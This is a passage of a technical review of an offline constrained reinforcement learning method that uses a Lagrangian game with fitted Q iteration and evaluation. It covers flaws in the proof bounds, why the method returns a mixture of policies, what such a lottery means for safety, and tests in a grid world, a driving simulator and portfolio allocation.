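The data requirement rises roughly as B⁴ because V̄ grows in proportion to B. Under the printed bound, keeping the cost error fixed also requires ε to shrink like 1/B, which raises the total to B⁶. The B⁶ figure comes from using one ε for both procedures. Only FQI regresses on the penalised cost, so the range V̄ applies only to FQI. FQE runs on c and g separately, and their ranges don't depend on B. Counting FQI and FQE separately brings the requirement back to about B⁴.

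Lemma C.2 also seems to require a very large B. In the F and S example, the main cost can be as high as 6, so with B = 30 and ω = 0.1 the lemma bounds the excess over the limit at 0.41. Always playing F exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so the lemma doesn't rule it out. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take B = 1,220.

The lemma is this weak because it lets the mixture trade violations for the entire range of the main cost. The best multipliers limit that trade. If they sum to Λ, a policy that exceeds a limit by x can undercut the best permitted cost by at most Λx. With exact estimates and exact best responses, the stopping test then gives

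largest excess ≤ ω/(B − Λ).

In the example Λ is 13.33, so B = 30 allows an excess of only 0.1/16.67 = 0.006. Hong and colleagues use this argument for their own algorithm. They assume the designer knows the margin φ in Slater's condition, scaled so that the multipliers can sum to at most 1/φ, and set B = 1 + 1/φ. The violation then shrinks as the players approach equilibrium, while B stays fixed.

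With imperfect estimates, the same reasoning gives a bound of (ω + E_FQI + (2 + 2B)E_FQE)/(B − Λ). For the errors assumed earlier, 0.5 for FQI and 0.01 for FQE, the bound is about 0.073. A B moderately above Λ is enough. Increasing it further does little to reduce the effect of FQE's errors, because the numerator also grows with B. Le and colleagues already assume Slater's condition, but they use it only to show that the two orders of play have the same value. If they had also used its margin, they would have had a much better constraint bound without more data.

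### Regressions that reuse their own data

Even with these corrections, the proof doesn't establish the theorem for the algorithm as it runs, because the algorithm reuses the same rows for several purposes. This reuse starts within FQI and FQE, where each regression's targets depend on a Q-function fitted to the same rows. The proof treats that function as fixed, so it assumes the targets are right on average.

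If a camera image appears once in a driving log, just before an unusually lucky stretch of road, a flexible network may learn that the image predicts a low cost. That image is also the next state in the previous row, so the low estimate goes into that row's target. On a new drive, the next image would be different and wouldn't have the same lucky value.

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, identify this as a mistake in the 2019 proof. In their comparison of earlier results, they call it "improper analysis" and list no valid data requirement for it. Their own proof also reuses the data, but it requires the regression to be accurate for every previous Q-function the network could represent, so the result holds whichever function the data produced.

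The repair increases the amount of data needed. In the analysis of Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, the number of rows needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε^{2+2d/α}, where d is the dimension of the state-action space and α measures how smooth the problem is. If α is four times d, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times under the 2019 theorem. The rate approaches the one Le and colleagues state only for very smooth problems.

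The alternative is to split the data so that each iteration has its own share, as Yang and colleagues did in a 2019 analysis that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues use for comparison. At the same smoothness, halving the error with splitting takes 4.8 times as much data. But doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), takes about 45 times as much with splitting and 32 times as much with reuse. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues therefore recommend splitting for short horizons and reuse for long ones. Their analysis still assumes independent rows, good coverage of every policy and a perfect fit to the training data at each iteration.

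### Policies chosen with the data that evaluates them

FQE's error bound and the bootstrap intervals apply to a policy fixed in advance, but the game uses the same log to choose its policies and to evaluate them. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for each fixed policy may not hold with that probability for a policy chosen because its estimates from the log were favorable.

Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, address this directly. They ask how much data it takes for the estimates of all policies in a class Π to be accurate at the same time, so that with high probability

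the largest |estimated value − true value| over all π in Π is at most ε.

The bound is uniform, meaning that each policy's estimate is off by at most ε, however the learner found the policy. If the learner picks the policy with the best estimate, that policy is at most 2ε worse than the true best one, because its estimate may be too favorable by up to ε and the best policy's too unfavorable by up to ε.

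Yin and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps. Their estimator counts transitions in the log, builds a model from the frequencies and computes each policy's value in that model. FQE with a separate value for every state-action pair and time step would give the same estimates, so their results are relevant to FQE. For one fixed policy, the number of episodes needed grows like H²/(d_m ε²), where d_m is the smallest positive probability with which the logging policy reaches any state-action pair at a given step. For all deterministic policies at once, they prove that H³S/(d_m ε²) episodes are enough, where S is the number of states. On a grid of 64 squares with 20-step episodes, the second figure is 1,280 times the first.

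They reduce this to H³/(d_m ε²), only 20 times the requirement for a fixed policy, by considering only policies that are nearly optimal in the estimated model. That result doesn't transfer directly to the game because it covers estimates of the reward the policy was chosen to maximise, whereas the penalty player needs an estimate of the constraint cost by itself. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the uniform approach to processes whose dynamics stay the same from step to step, as in the constrained problem here.

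The classification method by Agarwal and colleagues that inspired the game already had this protection. Its error allowance includes the Rademacher complexity of the set of classifiers, a measure of how well the set can fit random noise, so the allowance holds for all classifiers at once. Le and colleagues replaced this allowance with a bound for a single policy.

### Counting the ways to fail

The mixture contains T policies, each with its own estimates. If each estimate fails with probability at most δ, the probability that at least one fails is at most Tδ, whether or not the failures are independent. With δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, this bound is 1, which is uninformative. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be at most 64%.

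The published proof gets δ instead of Tδ by averaging over the T policies. If one of them is drawn at random, its estimate is good with probability at least 1 − δ. But the theorem is about the average constraint cost of the mixture, and one good estimate doesn't bound the error in that average. Nor does it show that the drawn policy meets the limit, because only the mixture has to do so. In the F and S example, a third of the draws produce F, whose constraint cost is three times the limit even if its estimate is perfect.

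The policies depend on the data, so adding up the failure probabilities of the T rounds isn't enough. The sum has to include every policy that the algorithm might have produced. If the policies were fixed in advance, it would be enough to replace δ with δ/T in the data requirement, which adds log T inside the brackets, or only about 14 for a million rounds.

A uniform bound does this with a single failure probability, however many rounds the game lasts. Hong and colleagues get theirs by adding up the failure probabilities of all policies in a finite class, which puts the logarithm of the number of policies into the data requirement. A grid with 64 squares and four actions has 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 89. For the same grid, at the accuracy considered earlier and with a separate value for each of the 256 state-action pairs, the quantity inside the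 brackets of the 2019 requirement is already about 10,800, so adding 89 increases it by less than 1%.

In small problems, the bound is already far too large, so including the missing count of policies would hardly change it. For neural networks, the set of possible policies is infinite, so the proof would need a measure of the set's complexity instead of a count.

### What a data split would repair

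Splitting the logged episodes can avoid part of the problem. Suppose FQI uses one half and FQE the other. The policies still depend a little on the second half, because FQE's estimates determine the next multipliers. But once the first half and FQI's random seed are fixed, only the multipliers can change the policy. If the algorithm rounds each multiplier to the nearest 0.01, then with one limit and B = 30 there are 3,001 possible values, so FQI can return at most 3,001 policies. With two limits there are about 4.5 million combinations, but the logarithm of that number is still only about 15. A bound that covers all the possible policies is therefore valid for any number of rounds, and it works for neural networks too.

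This split doesn't make FQE's targets independent of its own regressions. If each of 50 iterations used a separate share of the data, each regression on the driving data would have fewer than 1,900 of the 94,000 rows, even if the whole log went to FQE.

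## Why the result is a mixture of policies

The guarantees on cost and constraints apply to the mixture as a whole and need not hold for any one policy in it. In the two-policy example, the safe policy S alone has a main cost of 6. Choosing between the policies at random, with a one-third chance of running the fast policy F, lowers that cost to 4.67 and closes the duality gap of 1.33.

Tuning the penalty λ can't replace the lottery. At λ = 13.33, F, S and every lottery over them tie, and at any other λ either F or S is strictly better. Individual rounds therefore keep going above and below the limit, and only their average settles at it.

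### Three kinds of randomness

The mixture that Le and colleagues return draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Averaging the member policies' action probabilities in each state would leave only one randomized policy to store, but its costs would generally differ from the mixture's.

Suppose F takes a shortcut over an icy slope, with a main cost of 2 and a 30% chance of an accident, and S takes the main road, with a main cost of 6. If S started on the shortcut, it would turn back before the slope, for a main cost of 8. The averaged policy enters the shortcut with probability 1/3 and, once there, crosses the slope with probability 1/3. It therefore crosses in one episode out of nine and turns back in two out of nine, so its main cost is (2 + 2 × 8 + 6 × 6)/9 = 6. This is the same as S's main cost, but the averaged policy still causes accidents.

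The mistake is to count what S would do on the shortcut, since S never gets there. The correct average weights each member by how often it reaches the state:

π(a | s) = Σᵢ pᵢ νᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ pᵢ νᵢ(s),

where pᵢ is the probability of member i in the lottery, νᵢ(s, a) is its occupancy measure, and νᵢ(s) is the sum of νᵢ(s, a) over actions. In the example, this policy enters the shortcut with probability 1/3 and then always crosses the slope. It has the same occupancy measure as the lottery. Every cumulative cost depends only on occupancy, so it also has a main cost of 4.67 and a constraint cost of 0.1. It is a Markov policy, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

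The averages match, but individual episodes can still differ. Suppose each episode consists of three such trips. The lottery takes the shortcut on every trip in a third of episodes and never takes it in the rest. The Markov policy decides separately before each trip, so it takes the shortcut on all three trips in only 4% of episodes and never takes it in 30%.

### Why the conversion is hard offline

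The formula requires every member's occupancy measure, but FQE estimates only cumulative costs. Some offline methods do estimate a ratio w(s, a), which is a policy's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by that pair's share of the log. But turning this ratio into action probabilities requires the data distribution, which the learner usually doesn't know (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*). In a small grid, the learner can count how often each action occurs in each state, but with camera images almost every state occurs only once, so counting provides little information.

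A common workaround is to train a policy to imitate the logged actions, with each row weighted by w. Ko and colleagues prove that this can fail even in a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Training with their weights recovers the optimal policy when data is unlimited, but with a finite log it produces the worse policy with constant probability.

They also compared their algorithm with a variant that needs the extraction step, on eight simulated robot tasks. The variant's average constraint cost was 1.96 times the limit, compared with 0.30 times for the full algorithm, and its average reward was lower. On the two tasks with an ant-like robot, however, the variant got more reward while staying within the limit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extraction step, because the variant also optimises a different objective. The full algorithm avoids extraction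 but still randomises over policies, returning a random draw from those it has produced.

### When the gap closes without a lottery

A learner that can use any stochastic policy doesn't need a mixture of policies to close the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for bounded per-step rewards, assuming Slater's condition. That paper maximises reward, so the signs are switched here.

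The proof treats the lowest achievable main cost as a function of the limit. Given two limits and a best policy for each, there is a single randomized policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. This policy meets the average of the two limits, and its main cost is the average of their two main costs. The lowest cost at the average limit can't be higher than that, so the lowest cost is a convex function of the limit. A straight line therefore touches its curve from below at τ, and the steepness of that line is the multiplier that closes the duality gap.

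*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same theorem to argue that nonconvexity in the policy is not the obstacle in these problems. But the tie at the best multiplier remains, because a zero duality gap makes the primal and dual optimal values equal without identifying a policy.

This matters for the algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyse, which trains a policy for the current multipliers and then adjusts them. Their convergence theorem bounds the lowest value of the Lagrangian at the final multipliers. At λ = 13.4, that value is within 0.01 of 4.67, but the best response is S, which has a cost of 6. The abstract describes convergence to the optimal solution, although the theorem proves convergence only for the value.

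Limiting the policy class can bring the gap back. Paternain and colleagues consider a class that can match any random policy to within ε, where ε is the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. The max-min value for that class is then above the true optimum by at most

(c̄ + Λḡ)ε/(1 − γ).

Here c̄ and ḡ are the largest per-step costs, and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers for slightly tighter limits. With γ = 0.9, per-step costs of at most 1, Λ = 13.33 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.14.

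The theorem is of little use for FQI, which picks a single action in each state. If the optimal policy chooses one action with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3, every deterministic policy differs from it by at least 0.67 in that state, however large the network. Mixing whole policies avoids this problem, so Le and colleagues can use deterministic policies in the mixture. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with commonly used random policies, whose networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent every distribution either.

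Lagrangian Games with Fitted Q Evaluation for Learning Policies under Constraints from Fixed Data tests the effect of a limited policy class in a grid with two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when each best response was computed exactly. When groups of squares had to share the same action probabilities, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent couldn't learn to reach the goal.

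Uncertainty about the environment can also make the duality gap positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval, and the gap is positive unless the interval is a single point. The worst transition model for the reward may differ from the worst one for the constraint, so the reward and constraint values no longer come from a single occupancy measure. An offline method that guards against model errors by optimizing for the worst case therefore can't assume the gap is zero.

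### How many policies the mixture needs

The game adds one policy to the mixture in every round, but a good mixture needs far fewer. With one limit, the best mixture lies on a line between two policies in the plot of C against G. With m limits, m + 1 policies are enough, which is a classical result in the theory set out in Altman's book. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves a version for very general state spaces. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the bound to r + 1, where r is the dimension spanned by the limits that bind at the optimum. A limit that the best mixture meets with room to spare doesn't require an extra policy.

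A similar count applies to a single random policy. The constrained problem is a linear program over occupancy measures, with one equation per state and one inequality for each of the m limits. A corner solution has at most as many non-zero entries as equations and inequalities combined. Each visited state needs one entry for an action, which leaves at most m entries for additional actions. On a grid of 64 squares with one limit, an optimal policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one square, between two actions. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same argument for CVaR, a measure that averages over one tail of the reward distribution.

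Some problems need no randomness. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that deterministic optimal policies exist in a class of problems where no single next state has positive probability. Roughly speaking, the policy can then choose actions based on fine details of the state, such as the last digits of a temperature reading, instead of a coin flip. But a policy fitted to limited data may not be able to react to those details.

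Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, give a procedure for finding a small mixture of classifiers. It carries over to policies directly. After T rounds, the designer solves a linear program for the probabilities p₁, …, p_T:

minimise Σₜ pₜ Ĉ(πₜ) subject to Σₜ pₜ Ĝᵢ(πₜ) ≤ τᵢ + ξ for every limit i,

where ξ is an allowed excess. Every corner solution uses at most m + 1 of the T policies. If ξ equals the largest excess of the original mixture, that mixture also satisfies the program, so the best solution is at least as good on the estimates. In practice, Cotter and colleagues recommend searching for the smallest ξ that has a solution.

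In their test on census data with four fairness constraints, the procedure reduced 100 classifiers to three. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the test error fell from 16.3% to 15.5%. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, a single classifier remained, and the error rates fell from about 2% to between 1.6% and 1.7%. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) also found that the small mixture was often better than the uniform one. This is plausible because a uniform mixture includes every model from the early rounds, before the multipliers have settled. In the driving simulator, for instance, it includes the early policies that break the braking limit. With two limits, the linear program would leave at most three networks to store.

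Offline, the linear program treats FQE's estimates as exact, so it tends to choose policies whose costs FQE has underestimated. A small mixture also has fewer policies across which errors can cancel. In their work on separate validation data, Cotter and colleagues measure the constraints on the validation set in this step too. A policy learner could use held-out episodes in the same way.

### What a lottery means for safety

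If F's constraint cost is the probability of an accident, the risk is 10% before a policy is drawn at random, and either 30% or zero afterward, depending on the policy. If each episode is the treatment of one patient, a third of patients get the riskier treatment by chance rather than for a medical reason.

How often the operator draws also matters. If the operator draws a new policy for every episode, 1,000 episodes produce about 100 accidents. If the operator draws once and installs that policy in every vehicle, there is a one-in-three chance of about 300 accidents and a two-in-three chance of none. The expected number is 100 either way, and the theorem bounds only this expectation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make the same objection to mixtures and warn that any single policy may violate the constraints significantly.

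Training against a slightly stricter limit doesn't remove the problem. Hong and colleagues prove that their algorithm can then meet the original limit exactly, but the guarantee still covers only the mixture's average. Converting the lottery to a Markov policy doesn't remove it either. In the single-trip example, the Markov policy crosses the icy slope as often as the lottery.

A mixture can beat a single policy only because the limit applies to an average. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies a stricter rule, under which the limit must hold from every history that an episode can reach. Each member of a mixture must then satisfy the rule by itself. The best member is at least as good as the mixture, so a deterministic optimal policy exists. In the two-policy example, only S would remain if every policy had to meet the limit, and the saving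 of 1.33 would disappear because all of it comes from running F some of the time.

### Choosing one member of the mixture

A designer who wants a single policy has several options with different guarantees. The table shows the outcome of each in the two-policy example, assuming correct cost estimates and enough rounds. The last row covers methods that reward randomness during training.

| What the designer returns | Main cost | Constraint cost (limit 0.1) | What the theory bounds |
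|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all rounds | 4.67 | 0.1 | Average main cost and average violation |
| Cheapest member that meets the limit | 6 | 0 | Violation, up to the error in the estimates |
| Policy from the last round | 2 or 6 | 0.3 or 0 | Neither |
| Final policy of a last-iterate method | close to 4.67 | close to 0.1 | Both, averaged over the policy's random actions |

Le and colleagues suggest choosing the best member of the mixture according to its FQE estimates. With one limit, at least one member has an estimated constraint cost no higher than the mixture's, and at least one has an estimated main cost no higher than the mixture's, but these may be different members. With several limits, every member may violate at least one. For example, if policy A has constraint costs of 0.15 and 0, and policy B has 0 and 0.15, an even mixture meets a limit of 0.1 on each, but neither policy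 meets both limits.

The best single policy may not be in the mixture. Suppose the class also contains a policy M with C = 5 and G = 0.08. M meets the limit, and its C is 1 lower than S's. Its Lagrangian, 5 − 0.02λ, is below F's only when λ is above 13.64, and below S's only when λ is below 12.5. M is therefore never a best response, so it never enters the mixture. Cotter and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the models form a rectangle and the objective is strictly concave. The best responses are always at the corners of the rectangle, and every corner violates a constraint, so choosing among past best responses would never produce a permitted model.

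In practice, using a single policy instead of a mixture may lose little. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Agarwal and colleagues also tried single classifiers, found by a grid search over the multipliers, and that these generally did as well as the mixtures on test data. A rich class may contain many policies close to the best mixture, but this isn't guaranteed, and a grid search becomes less practical as the number of constraints grows. Cotter and colleagues also suggest merging a small mixture of classifiers by voting or weighted averaging, but doing this with policies would repeat the state-by-state mistake from the icy slope example.

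Published results for a mixture don't always show how much its members differ. For their robot benchmarks, Hong and colleagues took a policy every 2,500 iterations and reported the average performance. The average is a reasonable estimate of what the mixture would achieve, but a designer who plans to deploy one of those policies also needs to see the individual results.

### Methods whose last policy converges

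Lu and colleagues note that practitioners normally use the policy from the last round, which is convenient. But in the two-policy example, the algorithm keeps switching between F and S however long it runs, so the last policy depends on when it stops. Lu and colleagues show the same oscillation for a standard method on a problem with one choice between two actions.

Their remedy is to reward randomness. They add a bonus of α times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, where entropy is a measure of how random the choice is. This makes the best response to any multiplier unique. If we treat F and S as two actions in a single decision, the best response chooses F with probability

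P(F) = 1/(1 + e^{(0.3λ − 4)/α}).

With α = 0.1, this probability is one third at λ = 13.56, so this multiplier now determines the right mixture, which no multiplier did before.

With the bonus set at α = 0.1, raising λ by 0.5 lowers P(F) to 10%, and lowering λ by 0.5 raises it to 69%, so λ has to be accurate. A larger α makes the policy less sensitive to λ, but in a problem with more actions it also gives more probability to poor actions.

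The basic algorithm of Lu and colleagues finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers, including the bonus, and then adjusts the multipliers according to the violations. At the end, it computes and returns one more policy from the resulting multipliers. A penalty on large multipliers speeds up convergence. Another version needs less computation because it updates the policy only once per round, starting from the previous policy. This works because small changes in the multipliers change the best response only slightly, so one update is enough to stay close to it.

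The number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε² when each round solves its problem accurately, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 4 times as many updates. With one update per round, the number grows like 1/ε⁵ (about 32 times as many), or like 1/ε^3.5 (about 11 times as many) if the first policy is already close to the best response. In their comparison of earlier work, the number of updates for a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues grows like 1/ε¹⁰ (about 1,024 times as many), and the method is limited to episodes of fixed length. Many of the other methods assume that an episode can start in any state, which isn't true of the grid world used by Le and colleagues.

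These results don't yet give an offline guarantee. The convergence rates are stated in terms of the number of policy updates, not the amount of data, and the main theorems assume exact values for every policy in a problem with finitely many states. Lu and colleagues extend the analysis to inexact values and to a simple parametric class of policies, but offline those values would have to be estimated with a method like FQE. If FQE underestimated F's constraint cost, the method would still converge, but to a policy that exceeds the limit. FQI would also have to change, since it returns deterministic policies.

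Even with perfect estimates, the final policy is random. It removes the need to store a policy for every round and stops the swings between rounds. But it still chooses F a third of the time, so the limit holds only on average.

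## The first tests: a grid world and a driving simulator

Le and colleagues tested the full algorithm in two OpenAI simulators, FrozenLake and CarRacing. In each, they collected a log, ran the game on it, then ran the resulting policies in the simulator to measure their true costs. They wanted to know whether the estimated duality gap closes as the theory predicts, and whether the returned mixture has a low main cost while meeting its limits. Both tests gave good results, but the grid world barely tests how the method handles a real trade-off.

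### The frozen lake

FrozenLake is an 8×8 grid with holes. The agent moves north, south, east or west from a fixed start, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The main cost is −1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The constraint cost is 1 for a fall, with a limit of 0.1. The log holds 5,000 episodes, the multiplier bound B is 30 and the step size is 50.

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the behaviour policy. In the main text, the policy follows the shortest path to the goal with some random suboptimal actions added. In the appendix, it picks a random action 95% of the time and follows a trained agent the other 5%. The first policy would concentrate the data along good routes, while the second would wander and seldom reach the goal.

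The main text also gives the limit as roughly 75% of the behaviour policy's constraint cost, which implies that the policy's cost is about 0.13. That fits the first description better, because the standard 8×8 map has ten holes and an agent that moves almost at random should fall into one far more than 13% of the time. But discounting could reduce a higher rate to 0.13, so this isn't conclusive.

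The estimated gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. In the simulator, the constraint cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the main cost converged to that of an agent trained online with no constraint. Both costs were also lower under the mixture than under the behaviour policy.

Matching the unconstrained agent means that the limit didn't worsen performance. An agent that falls into a hole can't reach the goal, so the main cost already penalises falling. If we ignore discounting, any policy that reaches the goal in at least 90% of episodes also meets the limit. The best multiplier is then zero, and a single run of fitted Q iteration on the main cost alone should have found a good policy.

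This also explains why the gap closed smoothly. Suppose every round produces a policy that always reaches the goal and never falls. Its constraint cost is 0.1 under the limit. With the update's sign corrected, a step size of 50 therefore cuts the multiplier from 15 to 0.2 after one round and to about 0.001 after two. The mixture's main cost is already optimal, so the gap is 0.1 times the average multiplier. The gap starts at 1.5, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, and drops below 0.1 after 16 rounds.

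The fast convergence supports the theory less than Le and colleagues suggest, because the step size is far larger than their theorem prescribes and almost any update rule that lowers unneeded penalties would have produced a similar curve. A grid where the quick route runs past the holes would have been a better test, because the penalty player would have had to find a multiplier between zero and the cap.

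### Driving from pixels

CarRacing is much harder. The state is a 96×96 colour image, and each row of the log stacks three of them to capture motion. The agent has 12 actions, which combine three steering positions with gas on or off and brake on or off. It has to cover at least 95% of a track divided into 281 tiles. It earns about 3.6 points for each new tile and loses 0.1 per time step, and the main cost is the negative of this score.

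One constraint counts braking actions, as a proxy for smooth driving, and the other adds up the car's distance from the centre of the track. Le and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent online with a standard method, DDQN (double deep Q-network), and set each limit at 75% of that agent's level. B is 10 and the step size is 0.01.

The log comes from randomised versions of the DDQN agent and has about 94,000 rows. The number of episodes is given as about 1,500 in the preprint but about 5,000 in the published version, with the same number of rows. The average episode would be about 63 rows long with the first figure and 19 with the second, while the longest lasted 469 steps. Either way, the typical episode is short and every episode starts at the same point, so the log probably covers the later parts of the track much more thinly than the start.

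The policy broke the braking limit in the first few rounds. After that, the mixture met both limits, and its main cost was comparable to the unconstrained DDQN agent's. The mixture also did clearly better than the behaviour policy on all three costs.

The driving result is better evidence than the grid world, because the early violations show that the limits ruled out some policies the algorithm would otherwise have chosen. We don't know how close the mixture came to the best permitted policy, because nobody has computed that optimum for the driving task and DDQN is only a baseline. If a policy can brake a quarter less while doing about as well on the main objective, then either the objectives conflict less than Le and colleagues suggest, or the DDQN agent could be improved.

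### Fixed penalties as the alternative

The obvious alternative is to fix the penalties in advance and train once. Le and colleagues first tried this with regularised least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), setting the penalties to the multipliers their own algorithm had found. LSPI fits a linear function, so they gave it features from one of their best fitted Q iteration networks instead of raw pixels. It achieved a low main cost but didn't meet the constraints acceptably. This may have been due more to LSPI's own limitations than to fixing the penalties.

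The fairer comparison is the grid search over penalties, which was run with both LSPI and fitted Q iteration. About 10% of the policies met both limits, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that figure covers both methods. If it does, and the two grids were the same size, about 20% of the fitted Q iteration policies must have met both limits, since none of the LSPI policies did.

Those rates look better once we count the computation. With two limits, one round of the game takes eight runs of fitted Q iteration or evaluation, while training one policy with fixed penalties and estimating its three costs takes four. Five rounds of the game therefore take about as much computation as ten fixed-penalty policies. (The project page of Le and colleagues labels some of its material "iteration 5", so the game ran for at least five rounds.) If 10% of the policies in the grid meet both limits, ten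 random picks have a 65% chance of including at least one that does. If 20% do, the chance is 89%.

With two limits, the game's advantage over a random search is probably modest. It should grow with the number of limits, since each one multiplies the size of the grid but adds only two evaluation runs to a round. Le and colleagues didn't test the algorithm with more than two limits.

### The policies inside the mixture

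For the driving task, Le and colleagues also plotted the range of costs across the individual policies in the mixture, alongside the behaviour policy's costs. They report that their policies met the constraints "almost always" and that the individual policies also tended to have a lower main cost than the behaviour policy.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to deploy a single member, and it suggests that the lottery added little. If the best permitted solution had required mixing, the policies from successive rounds should have kept moving above and below at least one limit, as F and S do.

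There are a few possible reasons why they didn't. The policy class may contain single policies close to the best mixture, or the penalties may have settled higher than necessary. The step size of 0.01 may also have been too small for the game to start cycling. At that size, a policy that exceeds the braking limit by ten discounted brakes raises the braking multiplier by only about 10% relative to the slack coordinate. The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations. It plots the spread as a band but doesn't list the members' costs or how many of them broke a limit.

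### What the design leaves open

Both logs come from policies that mix competent behaviour with random actions. This mix is close to ideal for fitted Q iteration because the data include both good routes and the consequences of leaving them. The grid has only 256 state-action pairs, so 5,000 episodes can cover most of the relevant ones several times. Logs from human drivers would be less varied because people rarely brake or swerve at random.

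The limits also depend on information that an offline designer may not have. Setting them at 75% of a DDQN agent's level guarantees that they are neither trivial nor absurd, but requires training an agent in the simulator first. A limit set by a regulation or by the physics of a brake pad could be much harder to meet. Tests at 50% and 25% of the baseline would have shown where the method starts to fail.

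The step size is 5,000 times larger in the grid world than in the driving simulator. Units explain part of the difference, because an agent can fall into a hole only once per episode, while braking and distance add up over many steps. But Le and colleagues don't explain how they chose either value. With a simulator, you can try several step sizes and keep the one whose policy drives well, but an offline learner can't test policies this way.

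Running the final policies in the simulator was the right way to test the method, and it showed that the true costs were within the limits in these two cases. A designer with only a log would have had to rely on the estimated costs, and we can't tell from two successes how often those estimates would be within the limits when the true costs were not.

### Reuse by other groups

Two other groups have built on the algorithm, but neither reran the original tasks. Bandi and Tulabandhula (2020), in *Off-Policy Optimization of Portfolio Allocation Policies under Constraints*, applied it to stock portfolios and published their code. Their policy sets the share of money in each stock and maximises the return, so the main objective has the opposite sign to the one used here. The constraint limits value at risk, here the loss that a one-dollar portfolio should exceed with only 5% probability. The logged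 data came from a trained trading agent in a simulator built on prices from 2012 to 2017.

They ran the game with three different estimators and two dataset sizes. The table shows the value at risk of the resulting policies.

| Estimator | 5 stocks, limit 0.05, N = 1,028 | 5 stocks, limit 0.05, N = 2,056 | 10 stocks, limit 0.035, N = 1,028 | 10 stocks, limit 0.035, N = 2,056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
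| Importance sampling | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.207 | 0.126 |
| Doubly robust | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.234 | 0.004 | 0.0352 | 0.025 |

Fitted Q evaluation led to the highest return in all four settings, and with the larger dataset it met both limits. But with the smaller dataset and five stocks, it produced the riskiest policy of the three, at almost five times the limit. Doubling the data cut that risk by a factor of about 60. A change that large suggests the results vary a lot from run to run, and the table has no error bars.

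The write-up also has problems. The constraints require each stock to have a weight above 0.2, but five such weights add up to more than 1, so no portfolio can satisfy them. The value-at-risk limit should hold at every step, but the algorithm only controls an expected cumulative cost. The printed pseudocode adds the multiplier times the risk to a reward that the policy maximises, which would encourage risk. It also repeats the mistaken minus sign from the 2019 multiplier update. The two errors partly cancel, because breaking the limit then shrinks the bonus for risk, but a non-negative multiplier could never turn that bonus into a penalty. The published code may well differ. Bandi and Tulabandhula show that the approach can be applied in another field, but their numbers are weak evidence that it controls risk.

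*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) reports the less favourable result. It used the 2019 algorithm as a baseline on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with a limit of 30 on discounted cumulative torque. Each log had two million rows, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. The algorithm diverged on all three robots and never learned a good policy.

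Xu and colleagues plausibly blame large errors in the estimated values of actions outside the data. The original algorithm compares a short list of actions, and the random exploration in the driving log had probably tried all 12 in many situations. A robot's torques are continuous, so Xu and colleagues had to use a version of fitted Q iteration for continuous actions. Fitted Q iteration tends to pick actions whose costs it underestimates, and this is far more likely to happen when almost every action it could consider is missing from the log. A shortage of rows is unlikely to be the cause, since these logs had about 20 times as many as the driving dataset.

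This result is limited as a refutation because Xu and colleagues ran the algorithm outside the discrete setting it was designed for, as a baseline in a paper that proposes a competitor. They also didn't test the effect of continuous actions separately from that of narrow data. But they do identify the assumption that the behaviour policy explores enough, which both 2019 experiments satisfied by construction.

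## Weaker data requirements and pessimistic estimates

The game needs data on far more than the policy it eventually returns. After each round, the penalty player compares the latest policy's constraint cost with the limit, so FQE has to evaluate every policy the game tries. While the multipliers are low, these policies tend to be reckless, and a log from careful drivers has little data on them. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that covering every policy would require data on every dangerous state and action, which is impractical.

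### Why pessimism protects only one player

With a single objective, a learner can manage with much less data by being pessimistic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the idea with a choice between several options, some of which the log has rarely tried. In terms of costs, the learner computes an upper bound U on each policy's cost and picks the policy with the lowest bound. If the estimate for some other policy π is off by at most e, then

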